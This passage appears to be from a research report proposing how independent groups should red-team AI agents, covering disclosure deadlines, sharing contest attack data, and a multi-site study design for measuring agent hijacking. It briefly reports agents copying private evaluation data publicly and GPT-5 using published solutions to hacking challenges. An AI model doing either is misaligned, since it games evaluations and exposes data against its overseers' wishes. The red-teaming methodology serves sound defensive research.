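*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) followed this procedure. The researchers got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published on November 28, 90 days later.

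The deadline matters because a company otherwise has little reason to hurry. In its 2026 principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable if the time is limited, but letting a company delay publication until it finishes a fix would amount to a veto. Ninety days can also be too long, since customers may have moved to a new model by then.

An agent's failures are partly random, so a developer that tries a reported attack only once may fail to reproduce it and wrongly close the report. The finder should therefore send the number of attempts and successes, the model version and the scaffold.

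It is also harder to say when a flaw has been fixed. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 2%, an attacker who can try 100 times still has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The finder should rerun the attack on the new version and publish both success rates.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more complete system. Testers would report flaws on a standard form, and developers would accept reports of all kinds of harmful behavior, including problems that a security team might not recognize as vulnerabilities. A shared center would pass each report to everyone affected.

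### When one attack works on several companies' models

A shared center is most useful when a flaw affects more than one developer, which seems to be common. In the late-2025 contest, attacks that broke the most robust model often worked on the others, so someone who finds such an attack should assume it threatens several companies.

This makes disclosure harder. The finder may not know whom to tell, and could break a second company's terms of service by checking whether the attack works there. The companies need a common deadline, because the first to announce a fix may reveal the attack to criminals, who can then use it against companies that haven't fixed it. Each additional recipient also raises the risk of a leak. If six companies each have an independent 5% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is about 26%.

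Publication deadlines are harder to set for open-weight models. Their developers can release a safer version, but they can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Waiting for every copy to be safe would mean never publishing, so the deadline has to depend on warning the people who run the model, who may be hard to identify.

Software security has long had neutral coordinators for flaws that affect many vendors. A government institute could play this role for agents. It could check whether an attack also works on other developers' agents, warn each developer with only the details that developer needs, and set a single publication date. Developers would have to let the institute test their models without first asking what it had found.

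### Who received the contest's attacks?

The late-2025 contest is a useful example because its organizers gave different groups different parts of the data. Dziemian and colleagues shared it as follows:

- Developers that were partners in the contest received the full attack data on their own models and on the open-weight models.
- UK AISI and CAISI received everything.
- The public received the testing software without the attacks, plus 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and on no closed model.
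- Anyone else could ask the organizers to run the benchmark of 2,679 attacks on a model.

The rule for developers is easy to defend, since no company gets a collection of attacks on its competitors' products. But the transfer results show that an attack on one model can also work on another. An attack found on Claude goes to Anthropic, and OpenAI might never see it, even if it also works on GPT models. It also isn't clear whether Google received the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which contestants broke more often than any other model. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the organizers' partners, but not Google.

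The two government institutes could fill this gap because they can see which attacks work across companies. CAISI says it will use the data to advise on future contests and improve its own security tests, but it doesn't mention warning affected developers.

The 95 public attacks let outsiders check that the software runs and see what a successful attack looks like. They are a poor test of a strong model because the organizers chose attacks that had failed on closed models. If a new agent resisted all 95, that would be weak evidence of how it would do against the other 2,584. Publishing them also carried some risk, since people may still be running the version of Qwen that the attacks broke.

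### Openness, misuse and compromises

When data is open, others can find mistakes by rereading disputed transcripts, recalculating the margins of error, and checking whether a judge model rewarded the wrong thing. This matters more in a young field, and Cotra argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on the private judgment of a few evaluators. Openness also helps small developers and universities, which would otherwise have to rediscover attacks that larger organizations already know.

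The main argument for restriction is that criminals can use a working attack as soon as it is public, while a fix may take months to reach every user. Publication can also spoil the test, because developers may train their models on the published attacks, either deliberately or unintentionally through data collected from the web.

Companies keep evidence secret to protect themselves from competitors as well as to prevent misuse, and the two reasons justify different redactions. A criminal could use the text of an attack but would gain much less from a break rate, which is often what a company's sales team would most like to hide. A study should state which reason applies to each thing it withholds.

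| Compromise | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a record of every attempt, without the attack text | Break rates, margins of error and how much depends on a few attackers | Not whether the judge was right |
| Publish only attacks that fail on the leading models | Whether the software works | They show little about strong agents |
| Run hidden attacks for anyone who asks | How another agent does on the same test | The organizers control the test and see the results |
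| Give everything to a few independent institutions | Whether the attacks work and the verdicts are right | Everyone else has to trust those institutions |
| Publish everything after a fixed delay | Everything, eventually | Some attacks will still work on older models |

The first of these is probably the most worthwhile, and the contest's organizers could have gone further with it. A statistician who wants to recalculate a success rate needs the model, the scenario, the verdict and an anonymous code for the attacker, but not what the attacker wrote. Independent institutions can then check a random sample of the full transcripts and publish how many verdicts they would change. At least one of these institutions should have no financial or political stake in which company does well, which may be difficult for an institute whose government is promoting its own AI industry.

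## What would a sound joint study look like?

A joint study can fail because of its design, even with good access and the freedom to publish. The design proposed below draws on the evidence on replication projects, joint tests and contests, and nobody seems to have run a study quite like it. Twelve sites (seven universities, two government institutes and three independent evaluators) would attack three office agents from different developers over sixteen weeks. Another team could reasonably choose different numbers.

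| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | All sites explore freely and propose scenarios |
| 4–5 | The protocol group picks the scenarios, and engineers build them |
| 6 | Three sites run a pilot |
| 7 | The groups fix faults, preregister the study and record how the agents behave at the start |
| 8–11 | Sixty attackers work on the agents, and other sites repeat their breaks |
| 12 | Sites finish the repeats |
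| 12–13 | Raters judge the transcripts, and the panel settles disputes |
| 14 | The analysis group runs the planned analysis |
| 15–16 | Sites and developers comment, and the coordinator publishes the results |

The study's schedule should start only when the money, access agreements and ethics approvals are in place. Vaidis and colleagues report that an ethics review can take weeks at one institution and several months at another. They recommend a dedicated ethics coordinator who collects every site's requirements and expected waiting time early. Including this preparation and time for corrections afterward, the whole project would take about a year and cost a little under $2 million at the prices assumed earlier.

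### Choose the claim, then the scenarios

The organizers should begin by writing the sentence they hope to publish, with a blank for the number, such as "When a trained attacker has twenty tries and controls one piece of text that the agent reads, the agent takes the forbidden action in __% of campaigns." A campaign is one attacker's twenty tries at one agent in one scenario.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest defining such a claim by what counts as success, which goals the attackers might have, and the conditions they work under. In this study, an attack succeeds if the action log shows the forbidden action, even if the agent hides it from the user. The goals are things a criminal might want from an office agent. Attackers see the agent's replies but not its private reasoning.

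A single average would mix trivial failures with disastrous ones. Of the five malicious tasks that CAISI tested, the mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most severe was stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The protocol group should sort the scenarios into levels of harm before any attacks begin, and the report should give a rate for each level.

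In the first three weeks, every site explores closed copies of the agents' working environments and proposes up to five scenarios. Social scientists have used a similar process to choose what to test. Baumgartner and colleagues describe the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, in which researchers, nonprofit workers and activists submitted 252 ideas for increasing Americans' commitment to democratic principles. With an advisory board, the organizers picked 25 and tested them on about 32,000 people. Wider input can help even after long preparation. In the Many Smiles Collaboration, a small group of experts spent nearly a year on a design, and feedback from a broader group still led to substantial changes.

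The protocol group picks 36 of the roughly 60 proposals to cover different kinds of harm and tools. It should ignore how often each scenario led to a break during exploration. If it kept only the scenarios where agents had already failed, the final rates would be higher than the rates for office work in general. The report can still include breaks from the exploration phase as existence findings, but they don't count toward any rate.

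Attackers use 24 of the scenarios in the main study, and the protocol group locks the other 12 away as a reserve. Once the group freezes the set, it can repair scenarios but not replace them.

### Pilot and preregister

The pilot should catch bugs in the test software early, since even widely used software has them. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, a leading public framework for testing agent hijacking, including fixing bugs in its standard scenarios.

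The three pilot sites should differ as much as possible, and at least one should be new to this work. Each site runs the 24 main scenarios without an attack to check that a competent agent can finish the task, then with a few old attacks to check that the scoring program detects successful ones. The analysis group runs its code on the pilot data and on simulated data with a known difference built in. The group should check before week 8 whether the code can recover that difference.

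The preregistration then sets out the claim, the scoring rules, the settings to fix or vary, the analysis code and the reasons for excluding a run. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that preregistration also prevents later arguments within the team about the best analysis. The scenarios have to stay private, so the group publishes a hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. Outsiders who see the scenarios later can check that they are the originals.

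### Check that the agents stay the same

Each developer agrees to pin its agent, keeping one version of the model and scaffold available and unchanged until the end of week 12. The sites should still check that the agent hasn't changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers that offer pinned versions may still change the software and hardware behind them, or modify a model in response to new jailbreaks. Outsiders rarely monitor for such changes.

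In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 commercial model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one confirmed case, the provider had redirected requests to a different model. If the three agents in the joint study changed at the same rate, the chance of at least one changing during the five weeks of attacks and repeats would be about 50%. The real risk is probably lower, because the monitored services were mostly cheap and the developers in the joint study would have promised not to change anything. But a provider can also change a model's behavior by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

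Their detection method looks for very short prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. A tiny change to the model makes one word more likely, so sending the same prompts a few times can reveal the change. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year for an average service in their sample. The method doesn't work for every model, especially if the provider hides the model's reasoning, and it can't show whether a change matters for security.

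For that, the sites need a control set, which they rerun every week. It contains 50 old attacks, each run ten times on each agent. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of change between two versions:

*D* = the probability that the same request leads to a different outcome.

*D* won't be zero even if nothing has changed, because agents behave partly at random. If an attack works with probability *p*, two runs on the same agent will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% for an attack that works half the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from the same model to see how much apparent change is noise. The sites should do this in week 7 by running the whole control set twice.

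They also need to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. With 500 runs a week, and attacks that mostly work between 20% and 80% of the time, the change in the average success rate has a standard error of about

√(2 × 0.2 / 500),

or 2.8 percentage points, where 0.2 is a typical value of *p*(1 − *p*). The study makes 15 such comparisons (three agents for five weeks). An alarm at two standard errors would have roughly a 50% chance of going off at least once for no reason. At three standard errors, or about 8.5 points, the chance is below 5%, but the check will miss smaller changes. The coordinators should publish this limit instead of reporting that the agents "did not change".

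An average can also hide changes that cancel out or affect only one kind of behavior. Kaplan deliberately trained changes into two small open models and found that an overall score missed shifts that were clear in particular traits. One model still gave acceptable answers when it could reason first, but behaved noticeably worse with reasoning switched off. The sites should therefore analyze the results for each type of attack separately and keep the reasoning setting fixed. Where the developer allows it, they should also run the control set with reasoning turned down at the start and end of the study.

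If an agent changes, the analysis group treats the old and new versions as separate agents. Every site works on all three agents every week, so a change affects all the sites at about the same time and is unlikely to look like a difference in skill between them.

### Give every agent the same effort

Each site provides five attackers. Each attacker is randomly assigned eight scenarios and runs one campaign against each agent in each scenario, for a total of 480 attempts. The 60 attackers together make 28,800 attempts in 1,440 campaigns, or 480 campaigns per agent. Software hides the agents' names, and it randomizes their order so that the same agent doesn't always come last, when attackers have had the most practice. If an agent goes offline, as one model did for part of the late-2025 contest, attackers make up the missed attempts later.

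An attacker who succeeds early uses the remaining tries on a different approach. This makes the collection of attacks more varied without affecting the main result, which depends only on whether a campaign produced at least one break.

Suppose attackers break an agent in 30% of campaigns and the correlation between campaigns by the same person is 0.1. The 480 campaigns then give about as much precision as 280 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 5 points. Differences between sites and scenarios will widen it. The study could therefore distinguish an agent broken in 20% of campaigns from one broken in 35%, but probably not 25% from 30%.

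### Repeat every break at another site

When the scoring program reports a break, the coordinator's software sends the attack to a randomly chosen second site. That site runs it ten times in a fresh copy of the scenario and gets the same credit whatever the result. It also tries the attack twice on each of the other two agents, to see whether other developers need a warning.

The repeats measure how reliable the attack is. If it fails all ten times, the original break may still have been real, because the attack may work only occasionally, and the log of the original run records what the agent did. The study should count the break but label it as unrepeated, and also report each rate without such breaks.

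If all ten repeats fail, the original site also runs the attack ten more times. An attack that works at one site and never at the other points to a difference in their set-ups, such as an extra permission or a file left over from an earlier run. Sites would miss such differences if they repeated only their own breaks.

If 3.5% of attempts produce a reported break, the second sites will have about 1,000 breaks to repeat, which means about 10,000 runs. The software can do nearly all of this automatically, so people are needed mainly when the sites' results conflict.

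### Judge, analyze and publish

Raters from other sites judge the reported breaks and a random sample of the other attempts without knowing which agent or site was involved. They should check a separate sample from each agent, because a judge model can make different errors on different agents. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail 50% of the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, on average it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

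The analysis group sees only code names for the agents until it has run the preregistered analysis. Its statistical model groups campaigns by attacker, site and scenario, and the report gives each site's result and the pooled result. Anyone can suggest further analyses afterward, but the report has to label them as unplanned.

Developers learn right away about attacks that endanger current users, and about the rest by the end of week 12. They can fix their public products at any time, provided the pinned version stays unchanged. The report in week 16 contains the rates and an anonymous record of every attempt, but no attack texts. Details that are safe to release follow when the 90-day disclosure period ends, around week 25.

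### Who decides what?

To keep people from assuming that somebody else will act, Vaidis and colleagues recommend making the formal structure and decision authority explicit. The proposed study has five roles:

- The coordinator runs the schedule and the budget and assigns repeats. A deputy has access to every file and account in case the coordinator leaves.
- The protocol group has five members from different sites. It chooses the scenarios and scoring rules, and after week 7 can only correct faults. It records the date and reason for each correction.
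- The analysis group has three members who neither attack agents nor write scenarios. It decides which numbers answer the preregistered question.
- The security officer can stop any run, or every site at once, without asking anyone. Restarting requires the agreement of both the officer and the coordinator.
- The dispute panel has three members from outside the twelve sites. It rules on contested breaks, authorship and developers' requests to remove material.

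Developers have no seat in any of these groups. They can comment on the draft, appeal a verdict and publish an objection, but they can't block the report.

Baumgartner and colleagues describe several ways to handle disagreements, including further talks with a mediator and a ruling by a neutral person whose decision both sides agree in advance to accept. A sixteen-week study leaves little time to reach consensus, so the parties should get three working days to agree before the panel takes over. The security officer's decisions should be exempt from this process, with the panel able to review them later, because an agent that is attacking a real company has to be stopped immediately. UK AISI contained an incident within about an hour in July 2026, which a committee of twelve sites would struggle to do.

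The table shows which failure each choice is meant to prevent, and what could still go wrong.

| Design choice | Failure it prevents | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim first | Sites measure different things under one name | The claim may be too narrow to be useful |
| Explore before freezing scenarios | The test covers only what the organizers imagined | Three weeks favor failures that are quick to find |
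| Pilot at three dissimilar sites | One bug spoils the results everywhere | Some faults appear only at other sites |
| Preregister tested analysis code | Analysts choose a method after seeing the results | The planned method may still be a poor one |
| Pin versions and rerun a control set | An unnoticed update looks like a change in the attackers' skill | Small changes escape detection |
| Assign equal campaigns at random | An agent looks weak because it attracted the best attackers | People may guess which agent they are attacking |
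| Repeat each break at a second site | Flukes and local faults look like reliable attacks | Ten failures don't prove that an attack never works |
| Rate blind, with checks for each agent | Judging errors favor one developer | An agent's writing style may reveal its identity |
| Keep analysts separate from attackers | People with a stake in a result influence the numbers | Analysts have opinions too |
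| Let one officer stop everything | Agents cause harm while people debate | Some stops will be unnecessary |
| Use an outside dispute panel | The most persistent site or developer wins | Qualified outsiders are hard to find |
| Hold scenarios in reserve | Training for the test looks like general safety | The reserve can leak |

### Is sixteen weeks too slow?

Developers can release a new model before the study ends, and findings about the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of contest attacks, 45% worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

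The sites can replay their collection of attacks on a new version in about a day. A high success rate would show that the old problems remain, but a low one would be much less informative because new attacks might still work. The replay should therefore come with a short round of fresh attacks. If one attacker from each site spent a week on the new version and ran eight campaigns, the 96 campaigns would give a margin of about 12 points, which is too wide for a close ranking but narrow enough to detect a large improvement.

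Later rounds would also be faster because the software, contracts and rating rules would already exist. A second full round could probably fit into ten weeks. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their benchmark every quarter, which would be a sensible target for a joint study too.

Even with this design, a joint study would be too slow to show whether a model is safe to release next week, so developers and the evaluators working inside them would still have to do that testing. The joint study is better suited to checking whether their methods find what independent attackers find.

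### Will a shared protocol make attackers think alike?

Dziemian and colleagues point out that contestants may have arrived at similar attack templates because they already knew the same techniques.

The proposed protocol fixes the scenarios, the number of tries and the scoring, but not the attacks. Sites don't show each other their attacks until week 12. Half of each scenario's attackers, chosen at random, receive a variant with different wording or a different scaffold. The coordinator could vary the briefing in the same way by giving some sites examples of harm and others only definitions, since Feffer and colleagues found that such differences affected automated attackers.

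The sites can also measure how varied their attacks are. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to describe the strategies in each contest submission. They grouped more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, then narrowed those to 27 strategies. If the twelve sites produce only five strategies between them, their agreement should count as weak evidence. If each new site adds several strategies, the organizers have a good reason to recruit more sites.

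This is only a partial answer, because the sites will probably all hire people who read the same papers, and counting strategies can't reveal one that nobody thought of. Recruiting a few attackers from other professions, such as fraud investigators or office managers, would probably add more variety than another computer science department would.

### Can developers train against the scenarios?

Whenever a site attacks a commercial model, the scenario passes through the developer's servers, which gives the developer a chance to learn it. An access agreement can forbid the developer to train on this data, but outsiders can't easily check whether the developer complies. Training on the scenarios wouldn't affect the pinned version, but it could make the next version look safer than it is.

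The study needs the 12 reserve scenarios to check whether a developer's fixes work beyond the 24 known scenarios. Engineers test the reserve only with an open-weight model on a site's own machines, so no target developer sees it. When a new version comes out, attackers try both the old and new versions on both sets. If the break rate falls from 30% to 5% on the known scenarios but only from 30% to 25% on the reserve, most of the improvement is limited to the known scenarios. If both rates fall to 5%, the improvement is probably general, and it doesn't matter much whether the developer trained on the known scenarios.

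General improvement is plausible because the same weakness can appear in different environments. The attacks that CAISI and its British counterpart wrote for one simulated workplace also worked in three other environments, including travel and banking.

Using the reserve exposes it, so the sites need to write about a dozen new scenarios for each round. They also have to protect the reserve from the agents. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) notes that in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also look for published answers when they can. In one of its evaluations, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge using a solution from the internet. The reserve should stay on machines that no agent can reach until the sites need it, and somebody should search the transcripts for signs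 that an agent has seen a scenario before.

### Do automated attackers make human sites unnecessary?

This is the strongest of the four objections, and it will probably get stronger. OpenAI's GPT-Red did much better than human contestants in a replay of the late-2025 contest. AI agents also compete well with professionals in ordinary security testing. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten professionals, and some versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The AI agents raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces, but newer models may have narrowed those gaps.

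Automated attackers are also relearning less with each new task. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes a system that saves testable explanations of an agent's weaknesses and can reuse them on other tasks. Many earlier systems saved only attack texts or strategies.

The study should therefore include automated attackers instead of assuming that people are better. Each site runs one under the same rules as a human, with eight scenarios and twenty tries per campaign. This adds 5,760 attempts and costs about $6,000. The sites should use several programs to keep the attacks varied. If the software finds everything the humans find, the next round can spend much less on human attackers.

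That would remove attackers, but several institutions would still be needed to decide which outcomes to forbid, check the results and publish findings that a developer dislikes. More automated attacks also mean more reports to check. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, ended its bug bounty in early 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed its developers. Submission forms, detectors of AI-written text and reputation systems had not solved the problem. A joint study can at least limit the number of reports by fixing the number of attempts, and a program can discard any report whose action log shows no forbidden action.

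The study may not need twelve sites if software does most of the attacking. Five or six could be enough to repeat breaks and rate transcripts independently, though the pooled rates would then apply less clearly to other sites.

### A smaller version for three universities

Three universities without special access could run a useful study in about eight weeks. They would attack two agents: an open-weight model in an open-source scaffold, and a commercial model available through an ordinary account. Before starting, they would need to check that the commercial provider's terms allow the work, or get written permission. If the provider refuses, they could use a second open-weight model.

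Each university supplies four attackers. There are eight scenarios, some adapted from AgentDojo and some new, and each attacker runs one campaign per scenario against each agent. That makes 96 campaigns per agent and 3,840 attempts in total. The second university tries to repeat the first university's breaks, and the third judges them. The other two universities' breaks rotate in the same way. One university provides the coordinator, another provides the security officer, and a researcher from outside the group settles disputes. Everything runs in a closed local network, apart from the connection to the commercial model.

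The open-weight model is easy to pin because each university can download the same file and keep it. For the commercial model, the universities can use the daily check and a smaller weekly control set. They can't stop the provider from changing it, so they should finish all campaigns against it within a week or two.

This study could still show convincingly that a failure can happen. If an agent leaks a user's files, a second university reproduces the leak seven times out of ten, and a third confirms it from the logs, a larger consortium would add little to that evidence. The study could also detect a very large difference between the two agents.

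It could no longer measure the break rate precisely. Under the same assumptions as before, an estimated rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Differences between sites would widen that margin, but three universities are too few to estimate well by how much. If no campaign succeeded, the true rate could still be around 5%. When an attack on the commercial model failed, the universities couldn't tell whether the model's training or a separate filter had stopped it. With only two agents and eight scenarios, they couldn't rank the industry's agents or say whether any of them was safe to use.
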